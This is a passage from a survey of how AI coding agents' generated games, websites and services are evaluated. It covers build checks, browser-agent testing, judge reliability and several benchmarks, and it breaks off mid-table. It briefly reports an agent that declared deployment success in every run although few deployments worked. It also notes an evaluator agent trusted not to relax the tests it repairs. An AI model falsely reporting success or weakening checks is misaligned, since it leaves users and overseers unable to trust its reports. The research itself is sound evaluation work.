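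Giving zero for every failed run is also a problem, because the failure may have little to do with the software. *GameCraft-Bench* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) requires the agent to supply recorded key presses and mouse clicks that demonstrate its game. A project that doesn't launch gets zero, but so does a working game without a readable recording. DeepSeek-V4-Pro averaged 2.15% in June 2026, and it often ignored or broke the rules for recordings. MiMo-V2.5-Pro got zero on five tasks although all five games launched. Those games would at least have given a player something to play, unlike a project that fails to build.

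### How much the judge can tell

OpenGame's Intent Alignment varied widely between kinds of game:

| Genre | Intent Alignment |
|---|---|
| Platformers | 76.8 |
| Top-down shooters | 71.4 |
| Arcade classics | 66.5 |
| Strategy | 58.2 |
| Puzzle and interface-based games | 52.6 |

Jiang and colleagues explain that the logic of strategy and puzzle games is less closely tied to what appears on the screen. Anyone can see a character fall through the floor, but a match-three game may apply its rules wrongly without a warning or crash, so the agent doesn't notice that anything needs repair.

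A judge that works from screenshots has the same difficulty. One of OpenGame's published demonstrations is a card game in which several correct answers in a row make the player's spells stronger. A screenshot can show that a spell did 12 points of damage, but not whether 12 is right for a run of three answers. The judge will miss broken rules if it accepts whatever looks plausible, or fail working ones if it insists on evidence. Low scores on puzzles may therefore come partly from the agent and partly from the grader, and there is no way to separate the two from the published results.

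Descriptions differ on how thoroughly the script plays each game. The project's README mentions scripted interactions that check the controls, game progress, and winning and losing. *GameASG-Bench* lists OpenGame-Bench among benchmarks that combine evidence from play with other evidence. But Luo and colleagues write that the benchmark doesn't judge games through gameplay, and *GameAnything* (2026) describes it as grading rendered visuals with a VLM.

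These descriptions may be compatible, since a script can press keys while the judge looks only at the resulting pictures. A script that has to work on 150 different games without knowing their controls or layouts probably can't do much more than try common inputs, so it would rarely collect ten fish. *GameGen-Verifier* (Jia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by changing the running game's variables, so that a check on a boss fight can begin with the boss already in front of the player.

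Jiang and colleagues don't compare the judge's verdicts with human players' verdicts in their experiments. The closest evidence comes from other game benchmarks. In *SWE-Game*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) had people label particular behaviours in 100 games built by agents. Against those labels, a VLM judge that watched video reached a balanced accuracy of 78.4%, while checks that read the game's internal state reached 92.6%. Balanced accuracy averages the share of working behaviours that the grader accepts and the share of broken ones that it rejects, so guessing would give 50%. One of their examples is a platform game that draws its spikes correctly but lets the player walk through them unharmed.

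In SWE-Game, the VLM's scores for appearance agreed fairly well with people's ratings of 200 gameplay clips (rank correlation 0.83). This suggests that OpenGame-Bench's Visual Usability score is more trustworthy than its Intent Alignment score. But the SWE-Game judge had detailed criteria for each game and evidence from a finished reference game. OpenGame-Bench has no reference games, so its judge may well do worse.

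A judge can also be more lenient with some genres than with others. In a small check by Luo and colleagues on games built by one model, their judge almost matched people on card games but scored idle games, which largely play themselves, nearly 9 points too high. Errors of that size could explain part of the differences between genres in OpenGame-Bench, but probably not the whole 24-point gap between platformers and puzzles.

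### The benchmark's authors and the winning agent

Jiang and colleagues built both the benchmark and OpenGame, the agent that scored highest on it. This doesn't make the result wrong, but several of their choices suited OpenGame.

All the competing systems were told to use Phaser 3, a framework for browser games, even though the pipeline accepts any web technology. Without this instruction, models tend to put the whole game into one plain JavaScript file, and the comparison was meant to test whether they could build projects with many files. But the number of files doesn't matter to a player, and OpenGame comes with templates and instructions for Phaser. Some of the other systems might have made better games without the requirement.

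The five families of template also largely match the benchmark's five genres. OpenGame sorts each request into one of these families: platformers, top-down games, grid-based games, tower defence, and games that consist mainly of menus or cards. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the five families with a single general-purpose template and kept the full debugging system, OpenGame scored 65.4, 59.2 and 56.3, slightly below Cursor with the same model on all three scores. OpenGame's lead therefore depends on having templates for the right kinds of game. That helps someone who wants a platformer, but the advantage may not carry over to a more unusual request.

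A smaller concern is that GameCoder-27B, the team's own model, may have been trained using checks similar to the benchmark's. The paper describes reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts) based on unit tests, but according to the README, the rewards came from "OpenGame-Bench-style verifiers". However, this stage of training added only 0.4 points to Build Health, 1.3 to Visual Usability and 1.6 to Intent Alignment, and the winning system used Claude Sonnet 4.6 instead of GameCoder-27B.

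A test by another group would best show how much of the lead is general. A month later, *WebGameBench* compared 12 coding agents on browser games but didn't include OpenGame.

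## Build health: does the project install, compile, start and render

A generated project can fail before anyone uses it. OpenGame-Bench combines several kinds of early failure into one Build Health score, but a project can fail to install, compile, start or render for different reasons. Scripts can check each of these steps without using a model as a judge.

### Installing in a clean environment

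Most projects rely on packages of code written by other people. A project lists these dependencies in a manifest file, and a package manager downloads them along with any other packages they need. To test installation, the evaluator runs the package manager in a fresh container that has only the basic tools for the programming language. The evaluator records the log, the list of installed packages and whether the command succeeded.

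The container has to be fresh because agents install things while they work. An agent building the guesthouse site might install a calendar package by hand without adding it to the manifest. The site would then work in the agent's container but fail on the owner's server. In *BenchMeUp* (2026), agents created 198 benchmark tasks from software projects. For 108 of them, a step that had worked in the agent's container failed in a fresh one, most often because the build relied on something the agent had installed or left behind.

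In *AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)*, Vangala, Adibifar and colleagues (2025) had Claude Code, Codex and Gemini write 300 projects and tried to run each one on a clean machine. Only 205 projects (68.3%) ran as delivered. Although the prompts asked for a complete list of dependencies, 13 projects left out a package, but this caused only 10 of the 95 failures. Faults in the code caused another 50, and 16 projects were too malformed to process.

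The study also reports that projects loaded, on average, 13.5 times as many packages as they declared. One declared package can automatically bring in dozens of others, so this ratio isn't a measure of mistakes.

*Code That Works, Environments That Don't* (Vangala and Malik, 2026) is a larger study that covers 50 tasks in four languages, again with three agents. Vangala and Malik recorded which files each program opened while running to find out which packages it used. In the JavaScript projects, 62% of the packages in use were missing from the manifest. This figure includes packages that the package manager adds automatically, but the prompt had asked the agents to list those too. The JavaScript programs also never loaded 49% of the packages that their manifests declared. An installation check can't detect these unused packages, which don't harm the build but give the owner more code to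 keep secure.

The clearest omissions were in C++, where programs often need operating system libraries. Of the 32 C++ projects by Claude that failed at first, 28 needed a system library that the container lacked. Many developers' computers already have these libraries, so the projects could have worked there.

All of Gemini's Python projects ran in the 2025 study, but only 32% ran at the first attempt in the 2026 study. For Claude's Java projects, the rate was 80% in the first study and 18% in the second. The tasks, environments and model versions differed between the studies, so neither reliably estimates how often an agent's projects will install and run elsewhere.

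### Compiling the code

Compiling translates the source code into a form that a computer can run. For a website, this step often also combines many source files into a few that the browser can load quickly. The script records whether the compiler finished and any messages it produced. A compiler catches syntax errors, mismatched kinds of data and references to missing files, but it doesn't detect that `count_nights` returns 3 when it should return 2. Python has no separate compile step of this kind, so many of the same errors appear only when the program runs.

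The build command an evaluator uses also affects which errors appear. *A Consolidated Deployment Edition of a Microservice Core-Banking Platform* (2026) describes a project in which ordinary builds missed conflicts between 31 file paths through eight phases of work. The error appeared when the developers first published the software, because the list of files to ship is computed only during publishing.

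*ScarfBench* (2026) tests agents on moving Java applications from one framework to another. For a stock-trading application, it separately checks whether the development version starts, the production version builds, the packaged result runs, and the packaged result also runs in a container. An agent's project can pass the first check and fail a later one.

### Starting the service and getting an answer

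After compiling the project, the script starts the application and sends it a request. It records how long startup takes, whether the process keeps running, and the status code and content of the reply. This catches crashes, missing settings and servers that listen at the wrong address.

*ABC-Bench* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) centres its evaluation on this step. Its 224 tasks concern backend services, which answer requests from other programs and have no pages to render. In 92 of the tasks, the agent also has to write a Dockerfile, which contains the instructions for building the service's container. The pipeline then builds a new container from the agent's output, starts the service and sends it real requests, such as requests to post a comment and retrieve it.

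In January 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got about 78% of the services in these 92 tasks to build and start. About 80% of those passed the functional tests, for an overall success rate of about 62%. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 got fewer than half of their services to start, but more than 80% of those that did passed the tests.

Like OpenGame-Bench's averages, the 80% leaves out whatever failed to start, so it doesn't prove that containers are GPT-5's only problem. To find out, an evaluator would have to repair the containers and test the remaining services too.

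A reply from the server doesn't prove that the rest of the application works. The banking study points out that a container can start even if it can't reach its database or obtain its passwords. The guesthouse site might likewise return its front page but fail when it looks up a booking. A better test requests something that depends on the database and checks that the reply has the right content as well as the right status code.

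An agent's own report is weak evidence here too. *A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications* (2026) describes an agent that deploys applications made of several connected services. When the researchers removed the independent judge of the deployment's health, the agent eventually declared success in every run, but only four deployments passed a test with simulated traffic.

### Loading the page and seeing something

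A server can also respond correctly while the visitor sees a blank page. Many web applications send a nearly empty page and then fill it with JavaScript in the browser, so one error in that code can leave the page blank. The pipeline therefore opens the page in a headless browser and saves the console log, the failed network requests and a screenshot.

The console log shows many of the crashes in the page's code. Failed requests show missing files and calls to the wrong address, such as when the guesthouse page requests free dates from an address that existed only on the agent's machine. But a script that treats every error as serious will be too strict, because a missing browser tab icon also causes a failed request and doesn't affect guests. A page with a clean log may still be broken, because the code may suppress an error or a fault may appear only when somebody presses a button.

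A script can detect a blank screen by measuring how much the pixels vary, as OpenGame-Bench does with frame entropy, or by searching the DOM for visible text. Both methods can identify a completely white page, but both can also accept an error message or a loading symbol that never disappears. They also depend on timing, since a check that runs too early may reject a page that would have filled a second later.

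### Gates and graded scores

An evaluator can use these checks as a gate, giving a project zero overall if it fails any of them. This suits the guesthouse owner, who can't use a site that won't start. But a site missing one line in its manifest then scores the same as an empty folder, even though a developer could add the line in a minute.

A graded score keeps this difference but can make an unusable project seem fairly good. Suppose that installing, compiling, starting, loading without errors and showing something are worth 20 points each. A site that starts but shows a blank page with a console error gets 60 points. An agent that builds ten such sites averages 60, the same as an agent that builds six perfect sites and four that fail to install, even though none of the first agent's sites work.

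*Zero2Repo* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) shows that all-or-nothing scoring can hide large differences between failed runs. In the study, 18 combinations of model and harness each tried to build 17 programs from written specifications. A program scored 1 if it passed every hidden test and 0 otherwise. Of the 306 runs, 172 scored 0. In 95 of these, the program passed at least 90% of the tests. Another 51 never received a complete result, mostly because the agent reached the two-hour limit or stopped without submitting anything.

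Two models with nearly the same score failed for different reasons. Qwen3.8 Max solved six tasks and Kimi K3 solved five. Every program that Qwen3.8 Max submitted passed all its tests, but 11 of its 17 runs ended without a submission, ten of them at the time limit. Kimi K3 ran out of time only once, and its other 11 failures were programs that failed at least one test. More time might help Qwen3.8 Max a great deal, while Kimi K3 seems to need more thorough checking.

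A gate also magnifies the evaluator's mistakes. *WatchPoint* (2026) reports that researchers adapted an older benchmark of 50 web projects and put them all in one container image. The image lacked packages needed by frameworks such as Next.js and Angular, so the server couldn't start and the affected projects scored 0 out of 20 for reasons unrelated to the agent's code.

It makes sense to keep the gate for the final score but also publish where and why each failed project stopped. Readers can then see how many projects worked for users, and developers can see what to fix.

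### The first build and the repaired build

Agents can often fix a broken build once they see the error message, so a success rate means little without the number of attempts allowed. *OpenHarmony Bench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, August 2026) reports the rates before and after repair. The researchers tested eight models in the same harness on 153 tasks that involve adding features or fixing bugs in apps for OpenHarmony, an open-source operating system.

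The first build succeeded in 59.26% to 87.58% of tasks, depending on the model. After up to five rounds of repair, the range was 94.77% to 100%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro rose from 64.71% to 100%, overtaking Kimi-K3, which rose from 87.58% to 98.91%. During repair, the agents saw only the build output, so they could not fit their work to the results of the behaviour tests.

Vangala and Malik found even larger gains from repair. The share of Claude's Java projects that ran rose from 18% at the first attempt to 100% within ten rounds, and all 28 projects with missing C++ system libraries eventually ran. Most repairs took three rounds or fewer.

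*Vibenix* (Monis, Schwaighofer and colleagues, 2026) evaluates an agent that writes recipes for building existing software with the Nix package manager. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the agent repeatedly read the build errors and revised its recipe, and 95.3% of 466 packages built. An existing tool that used the same model but wrote each recipe only once succeeded on 5.6% of 427 packages. The tools differ in other ways too, but feedback from the build probably explains much of the gap.

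The first-build rate indicates how much repair a project is likely to need, which takes time and money. The final rate better reflects what people experience when their coding tool reads the errors and repairs the project automatically. If the tool doesn't do this, a low first-build rate matters much more to the guesthouse owner, who might not know what to do with a compiler message.

### Why the results are repeatable, and what disturbs them

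Build checks are the most repeatable part of the pipeline because they mostly rely on definite signals, such as whether a command finished or a server replied. Two evaluators who run the same files in the same environment should nearly always get the same result. A model's judgments of the same screenshot can vary much more.

Agents are far less consistent than the checks. When Vangala and Malik gave Claude each task three times, it never declared the same set of packages in all three attempts. So even with repeatable checks, an evaluator needs several attempts per task to measure an agent.

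Keeping the environment the same also takes work. If a manifest doesn't specify exact versions, the package manager may later install a newer version that breaks the project. Even fixed versions can disappear from the internet, so *BenchMeUp* recommends saving a snapshot of the whole container.

Another solution is to block network access, as Yang, Shi and colleagues do when they test a finished program. They copy the project folder into a fresh offline container and leave behind anything the agent installed elsewhere. This makes the result more repeatable, but a program with correct code can fail because one of its packages was outside the folder. A website that loads its maps or fonts from another company's server would also look broken in the test, even if it works for real visitors.

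A time limit can cause a slow build to be counted as a failure. Monis and colleagues allow seven minutes per build. *DDBench* (2026), a benchmark for debugging systems that run on several machines, allows 30 minutes for setup. It also runs its container checks one at a time, because containers running together compete for the computer's resources. Otherwise, whether a project passes could depend on how busy the machine is.

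Missing credentials and unavailable outside services cause a different problem. Vangala and colleagues counted 14 projects as failures even though they ran, because they needed something like a database or an external service to work fully. Tran and colleagues try to avoid this by telling agents which services they can use. The agent should leave out any feature that needs another service, or add a button that shows a "missing service" error. The application can then start without the service, but the owner doesn't get the feature.

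Tran and colleagues also require every application to start through Docker Compose, a tool that runs several containers together. Fixing the technologies makes the build much easier to automate, but the score then partly reflects how well the agent knows them. This effect can be large. In Vangala and Malik's study, Claude's first-attempt success on the same 50 tasks ranged from 96% in JavaScript to 18% in Java, so a benchmark that required Java would have given a very different impression from one that let the agent choose.

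The evaluator's measuring tools can also affect how an application starts or behaves. *WebCraftBench* (2026) adds code to each application to record which parts run during testing. If adding this code fails, the benchmark can test the application without it.

### What a passed build shows

A successful build shows that one version of the project, with a particular set of packages, passed the checks in one environment. If the evaluator only compiled the code, the application may still crash when it starts. Even if a page loads and displays correctly, its buttons may not work.

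On OpenHarmony Bench, 94.77% to 100% of the final projects built, but the models completed only 48.36% to 58.39% of the tasks. Li and colleagues count a task as complete if the app builds and passes all the behaviour tests for that task, which run on an emulated phone. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the only model whose final projects all built, completed 52.07% of the tasks.

The high build rates are less impressive because every task begins with an app that already builds. An agent that changed nothing would have a build rate of 100% and complete no tasks. The gap between build and completion rates was widest in the 50 tasks with detailed specifications, where at least 96.67% of the projects built but no model completed more than 34.67% of the tasks. These tasks have 2.78 behaviour tests on average, and the agent has to pass all of them.

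In Vibenix, the software already worked, so the agent only had to package it correctly. Monis and colleagues ran the checks that human maintainers had written for the same packages. In a sample of 267 packages, GPT-5-mini's recipes built 93.3% of the time, but only 74.0% of the packages with these checks passed them.

Claude Haiku 4.5 did better on these checks, at 86.0%. But when Monis and colleagues inspected 100 of its packages by hand, only 47% worked correctly. They suspect that some recipes used the wrong build function and so skipped the maintainers' checks. One kind of error was packaging a Python library as an application. The build succeeded, but other programs couldn't use the library as intended.

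They then let the agent install each package in a virtual machine, run it and revise the recipe. The share of packages that worked rose from 47% to 82%, while the build rate barely changed. The agent found many faults that it had missed when it only checked whether the packages built. The average cost per package rose from $0.15 to $0.33.

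## Operating the running program: scripts and browser agents

When an agent has built an application from nothing, the tester has never seen the page or its code. The tester can operate the running application with a script or a browser agent. A script performs the same actions every time but has to find particular elements on the page. A browser agent can follow written steps on almost any layout but makes mistakes of its own.

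### The same task for a script and a browser agent

Vals AI's benchmark leaderboard, *Vibe Code Bench v1.1.1* (2026), includes an example task called Zeeter, a website where users write short messages for their followers. A basic test of such a site is to log in, publish a message and check that it is still there after reloading the page. The script below does this with Playwright, Microsoft's open-source library for controlling a browser. Willison, a programmer who writes about coding agents, considers it the most powerful tool of its kind.

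```js
await page.goto('http://localhost:3000/login');
await page.getByLabel('Email').fill('ana@example.com');
await page.getByLabel('Password').fill('sunny-42');
await page.getByRole('button', { name: 'Log in' }).click();
await page.getByLabel('New message').fill('Hello from the pier');
await page.getByRole('button', { name: 'Publish' }).click();
await page.reload();
await expect(page.getByText('Hello from the pier')).toBeVisible();
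```

Every line except the reload depends on something the script's author had to know or guess. The script runs in seconds, costs almost nothing and runs the same steps on every submission. But it would fail a working site whose login field is labelled "Username", or whose publish button is a paper plane icon with no text.

A browser agent would get the same test in plain language:

1. Log in as ana@example.com with the password sunny-42.
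2. Publish a message that reads "Hello from the pier".
3. Reload the page and check that the message is still visible.

The agent works from a screenshot or a description of the page, so it will probably recognise the paper plane icon and type the email address into the "Username" field.

However, the agent might give up on a slow page, or see "Message published!" and skip the reload. *LiveEvalBench* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to check whether an "Add Segment" button changed its appearance under the mouse pointer. The agent moved the pointer onto the button, took a screenshot, saw no clear difference, tried again, and then marked the site as failing. This verdict was wrong because the agent had never looked at the button without the pointer on it, so it had nothing to compare the screenshot with.

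Some mistakes come from how the agent operates the page. In February 2026, Vals AI gave its browser agent new tools for elements such as date pickers and made it better at waiting for a page to respond. The guesthouse's booking form depends on a date picker, so an agent that handles date pickers badly could mark the form as failing even if guests have no trouble with it.

Browser agents also cost much more than scripts. In November 2025, Krishnan put the cost of testing one application at $10 to $20, often more than it cost to build. At the time, building an application cost an average of $6.66 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and $1.53 with GPT-5.

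In return, the evaluator can get a recording of the application in use. In *The Structural Engineer's Other Job*, Meiklejohn (2026) describes watching an agent tap an RSVP button and then check the feed, and finds thirty seconds of such video more informative than a 200-line Playwright script, "because the video shows the outcome, not the mechanism". Scripts can check outcomes too, as the last line of the one above does, but a person watching a video can also notice problems that nobody thought to test for, such as the page jumping to the wrong place afterwards. An automated pipeline gets this benefit only if its grader also notices such problems.

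Vals AI tried having a model read each finished application and write unit tests and Playwright tests to fit it, before settling on a browser agent alone. According to Krishnan, the agent covered the applications' functions thoroughly and agreed well with human testers. InfoQ's *The AI Productivity Paradox in Test Automation* argues that if tests are tied to a page's structure, using AI to write more of them only increases the number that break when the structure changes. This matters less for a benchmark, where the application stays the same after submission. A more serious risk there is that a model that has read the code will test what the code does instead of what the user asked for.

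### Fixing parts of the interface in advance

An evaluator can keep using ordinary scripts if the request specifies the elements the scripts need. This user-interface contract might require a login page at `/login`, fields labelled "Email" and "Password", and a button labelled "Publish". It could also require identifiers that visitors don't see, such as `data-testid="publish-button"` in the page's code, and let the agent choose the visible wording.

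Like the interface that GameASG-Bench prescribes, a contract makes the request less realistic. It can also make the task easier, because an agent told to include a publish button with a certain identifier is unlikely to forget the publishing feature. But an agent can lose points for leaving out an identifier even if the button works for every visitor. Contracts based on visible labels probably distort the task less, since a good form needs clear labels anyway, but they still rule out reasonable alternative labels such as "Username".

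The development company Evil Martians ran into this problem while designing Agents on Rails, a benchmark commissioned by the Rails Foundation, which supports the web framework Ruby on Rails. The benchmark's first two stages consist of small programming tasks and single features (Dementyev and Turner, 2026, *The Agents on Rails Files*). The instructions for these stages specify the code's interfaces, so ordinary Rails tests can check the results.

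Stage 3, released in October 2026, gives agents more freedom. Its tasks have several steps, and at each step a new session continues from whatever the agent left behind. Some tasks ask for a full application from scratch, which Dementyev and Turner treat as a black box and operate through a browser. If the task specifies an API (a set of addresses and data formats that let other programs use the application), the tests can send requests to it directly.

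Black-box tests also work regardless of programming language, and Evil Martians ran the same evaluations on applications written in Rust. But the tests still have to find things on the page. A later part of *The Agents on Rails Files* (Dementyev, Petrov and Turner, 2026) explains that the benchmark's conventional graders are still scripts, written as plain Ruby tests. Each one therefore has to tolerate different layouts or rely on something the task has fixed. Dementyev and Turner want the tests to tolerate as much variation as possible, because even two sessions with the same model may produce different but valid interfaces.

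Vals AI preferred realistic requests and left the labels and layout open, but Vibe Code Bench still has a weak contract between the request and the tests. Tran and colleagues fix the technologies and require every tested feature to be in the request or to follow clearly from it. The request must also mention any particular email address, user name or form value that a workflow needs, unless the tester can enter its own. These rules limit what the tests can require without specifying what a button looks like, so the requests seem much closer to what a customer might write.

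### How Vibe Code Bench tests an application

The March 2026 version of Vibe Code Bench has 100 specifications for web applications, including a habit tracker for one person, a parking reservation service, and an internal tool for approving a company's purchases. The specifications come with 964 workflows, which contain 10,131 substeps such as "log in" or "create a post".

GPT-5 wrote the first drafts of the specifications and workflows. Two product managers then edited them and checked line by line that the request covered everything the workflows tested. Another model checked for remaining mismatches and for workflows that depended on one another, and people fixed the problems it found. Of the 100 specifications, 50 are for validation and the other 50 are used for the published scores.

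An evaluation then goes through the following steps:

1. **Building.** The coding agent receives a specification and has up to five hours to build the application. It can use a terminal, a browser, and test versions of a database, a payment service and an email service.
2. **Deployment.** The pipeline starts the application and checks that it can reach it. If it can't, all the workflows for that application fail.
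3. **Operation.** For each workflow, the pipeline opens a fresh headless browser session. A browser agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the March study, follows the substeps and may take up to 100 actions. Each workflow uses its own accounts and data, so a message left over from one test can't affect another.
4. **Scoring.** The browser agent marks each substep as passed or failed. In March, a workflow passed if at least 90% of its substeps did, and an application's score was the percentage of its workflows that passed.

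The time limit initially caused some failures that had little to do with ability. According to Krishnan, some models scored zero because they were still adding features when the five hours ended and had not prepared the application for deployment. Vals AI then added a warning 30 minutes before the end. It had also considered limiting the number of turns, but commercial coding agents may not show how many turns they take.

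If the browser agent doesn't return a complete verdict, for example because it runs out of time, the workflow counts as failed. This avoids the problem in OpenGame-Bench, which leaves failed runs out of the average, but it counts some of the agent's failures against the application. The limit of 100 actions probably causes few of these failures, since workflows average about 10.5 substeps, which allows more than nine actions per substep. The agent is still more likely to reach the limit on an application with long forms or many menus.

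### What failed in March 2026

Tran and colleagues tested 16 models. GPT-5.3-Codex had the highest score, 61.8%, and Grok 4.1 Fast the lowest, 1.2%.

Individual applications varied widely around these averages. For the five best models, 12.8% of applications failed every workflow and only 8.8% passed them all. For the five weakest, 73.2% failed every workflow, although only 14.0% failed to start. Most of the weakest models' applications that failed every workflow had therefore passed the deployment check, and only the browser agent detected that they didn't work.

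Models scored lower on applications that used outside services. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.3% on the 37 applications that needed neither payments nor email, but 29.6% on the seven that needed both. Seven applications are too few for a precise estimate, but the average over all models also fell, from 34.2% to 13.5%.

Tran and colleagues also sorted the failed workflows by cause, leaving out applications that hadn't started:

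| Cause | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| A requested feature is missing | 46.7% |
| Authorization: users can't sign up, log in or get the right role | 20.4% |
| The application blocks an action that it should allow | 14.8% |
| Part of the interface doesn't appear, or the tester can't navigate to it | 6.0% |
| The application stores wrong data or its server logic is faulty | 1.9% |
| Other | 10.2% |

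The second and third causes together account for 35.2% of the failures. In both, the application blocks an action that the user should be able to take. The most common reason was a mistake in the database rules that control which records each user can read or change. For example, the guesthouse site might show its booking form correctly but reject every booking because the rules allow only the owner to add one.

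These figures count failed workflows, so one fault can be counted many times. If nobody can log in, every workflow that begins with a login will fail. The small share for wrong data may also be too low, because a browser agent can observe only what the application displays, and a workflow that fails at login never reaches the data.

The models had different weaknesses. Missing features caused 58.5% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's failures, while GPT-5.2-Codex had an unusually high share of authorization problems, at 30.3%. A developer could use this breakdown more easily than the overall score, because missing features and authorization problems need different fixes.

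### Testing one's own work

Models that used the browser more while building also tended to score higher. Across the 16 models, the correlation between browser calls per application and score was 0.72, and it was still 0.72 after Tran and colleagues controlled for how long the models worked. The number of file edits had almost no relationship with the score (0.09).

They use this to explain why two similar models scored differently. GPT-5.2 scored 53.5% and made 26.4 browser calls per application, while GPT-5.2-Codex scored 37.9% and made 9.4. GPT-5.2 also produced six perfect applications, compared with one by GPT-5.2-Codex.

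Testing plausibly helps, because an agent that tries its own login page can find out that the page doesn't work. But this is only a correlation, and better models may be better at both building and testing. GPT-5.2 also worked for 83 minutes per application and cost $17.75, compared with 32 minutes and $4.15 for GPT-5.2-Codex, so testing wasn't the only difference between them. With only 16 models, the usual 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.72 runs from about 0.35 to 0.90. To measure the effect of testing, an experiment would have to give the same model different amounts of browser access and compare the results.

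### The leaderboard in December 2026

Scores have risen considerably since March. On 3 December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led Vals AI's leaderboard with 83.5%, followed by Claude Sonnet 5.5 (80.9%) and Gemini 4 Neon (80.2%). High scores have also become cheap. GPT-6.2 Sol reached 79.5% at an average build cost of $3.23, while Muse Ember scored 64.0% for five cents in less than three minutes.

These figures aren't directly comparable with the 61.8% from March, because Vals AI changed the grading on 23 November. A workflow now passes only if every substep succeeds. When the browser agent reports a failed check, a second model examines the screenshots, the page state and the agent's actions, and the failure counts only if this evidence supports it. Vals AI also switched the browser agent to a newer model and repaired or removed impossible or ambiguous steps.

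Vals AI regraded applications that the models had already built and reports that all scores fell, so more lenient grading doesn't explain the rise since March. But the second model reviews only failures, so it can't correct a false pass. Grading now costs about $2 per application, which makes it much easier to repeat.

### Tests that adapt to the application

Vibe Code Bench fixes the test steps before anyone builds the application, while other benchmarks let the evaluator decide some of them afterwards. WebGen-Bench (Lu et al., 2025) was an early benchmark that tested generated websites without fixed scripts. Its 101 tasks involve building websites from scratch, and an agent explores the results in a browser.

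*WebCompass* (Lei, Che and colleagues, 2026) combines browser interaction with scripts written for each website. In 326 of the benchmark's 1,526 tasks, a model has to build a website from a text description, screenshots or a video. The rest involve editing or repairing existing pages.

The evaluator for these 326 tasks is Claude Code, a coding agent that can control a real browser. A model first writes a fixed checklist of interactions, expected results and points. Claude Code then clicks and types through the website, saving screenshots, the page structure and the console log. Next, it writes and runs JavaScript tests for each item on the checklist. Finally, it scores the website on whether it runs, whether it meets the requirements in the description, and how good its design is.

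When a test fails, Claude Code reads the website's code to find out why. It is allowed to change how the test finds an element, but not the behaviour the test requires. On a site like Zeeter, a test might look for `#publish` when the button's real identifier is `#send-message`. Claude Code can correct the identifier, but it can't drop the requirement that the message survive a reload. This rule addresses the weakness of the Playwright script above without a contract in the request. But it seems to rely on the model obeying it, because the difference between finding another button and accepting another behaviour isn't always clear.

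Lei and colleagues discard any score that has no screenshot, test result or console log to support it. This should prevent Claude Code from awarding points for features it never tried. Vibe Code Bench, by contrast, counts a missing verdict as a failure. If a discarded item drops out of the total, a website could score higher by having features that are hard to test.

The adaptable tests still need detailed requests. Lei and colleagues found that many everyday requests were too vague to grade automatically, because the evaluator couldn't tell a creative solution from a misunderstanding. They had a model expand each one into a design document that describes the content, interactions and appearance. Like a user-interface contract, this document makes grading easier by giving the coding model more information than most users would supply.

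In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 77.2 out of 100 on whether its websites ran, 69.0 on whether they implemented the description, and 62.3 on design. Lei and colleagues compared three judge models, and each evaluation with the most reliable one cost about $4.66.

*LiveEvalBench*, published in August 2026, gives the evaluator more freedom in choosing its actions. It has 100 requests and three evaluators, each a model with its own tools. The first builds the project and judges how much extra work this took. The second inspects the code. The third uses the finished website through a browser, without access to the code. They contribute 15, 30 and 45 points, for a maximum of 90.

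The criteria for a request are the same for every model that attempts it, but the evaluators turn them into different actions for each project. To judge the general criterion of "interaction experience", the browser evaluator first identifies the buttons and other elements on the page. It then writes a check for each one, up to five in total, such as hovering over it or clicking it.

A browser agent that works from screenshots can succeed where an ordinary script would struggle. One request was for a board for Gomoku, a game in which players try to get five stones in a row. The generated website drew the board on a canvas, so the DOM contained no squares or stones for a script to find. The agent located the grid in a screenshot, previewed where a click would land, placed a stone and took another screenshot. It then placed a second stone the same way and correctly confirmed that the two had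 different colours.

But the adaptation makes the scores harder to compare. If one check fails, the whole criterion fails, so a page with more elements is more likely to fail. If each element independently has a 95% chance of passing, a page with one button meets the criterion 95% of the time, while a page with five equally good buttons meets it only about 77% of the time (0.95⁵).

The verdicts also vary between evaluations. Wang and colleagues report that a request's score had an average standard deviation of 23.8 points with a single evaluation pass, on a scale up to 90. Repeating the evaluation three times reduced this to 17.6 points, which is still more than the 16.1 points between the best of the 11 models, Claude Opus 4.7, which averaged 70.7, and the last, Qwen3.5-27B, which averaged 54.6. Averages over 100 requests are much more stable than scores on a single one, so a developer shouldn't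 rely heavily on one project's result.

Of the scores in this study, the browser score varied most between models, from 19.8 to 32.7 out of 45. The models returned each project in a single response and couldn't run it first, so the score measures what they can do without testing their work. Agents that can open a browser may do considerably better.

### Fixed workflows and the evaluator's own plans

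A fixed workflow tests every application the same way, and people can check it against the request before using it. But someone has to write one for each new request, and it covers only what its authors thought of. If the guesthouse site lets guests cancel a booking but no workflow tests this, a broken cancel button won't affect the score.

An evaluator that makes its own plan can find the cancel button and try it. It can also work on a new request, which makes it more useful to someone who wants to check a single application and has no benchmark. However, a plan based on the finished application may leave out features that the application lacks. If the request called for a calendar and the agent never built one, an evaluator that only checks every button won't notice. This is a serious weakness, because missing features caused nearly half of the failures in Vibe Code Bench.

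WebCompass and LiveEvalBench reduce this risk by deriving criteria from the request and letting only the method of checking them change. But the criteria also have to count towards the score. LiveEvalBench has criteria for the features in each request, yet it awards its 45 browser points for visual quality and interaction experience and doesn't score those features separately. A missing calendar might therefore lower a site's score less than it would in Vibe Code Bench, where every workflow that needed the calendar would fail.

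A developer working on one application can use both approaches in turn. When an agent finds a fault by trying out the software, Willison tells it to write an automated test that fails because of the fault, then fix the code until the test passes. By then the layout is known, so a script can find the right button and repeat the check after every later change at almost no cost.

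## Judging appearance and usability

A website can pass every workflow test and still look bad or confuse its visitors. Benchmarks often judge this with a single "visual quality" score, which can combine whether anything appeared on the screen, whether the page matches a given design, whether it looks good, and whether a person can use it. For example, OpenGame-Bench's Visual Usability score combines a check for blank or frozen screens with a model's judgment of what is on the screen.

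The answers can differ for the same screen. Suppose the guesthouse owner gives the agent a designer's picture of the booking page. The agent reproduces it faithfully, including a large photo, elegant lettering and a calendar that shows free dates in pale grey on white.

| Question | Usual method | Result for the guesthouse page |
|---|---|---|
| Did anything render? | Pixel measures | Yes, the screen is full of varied content |
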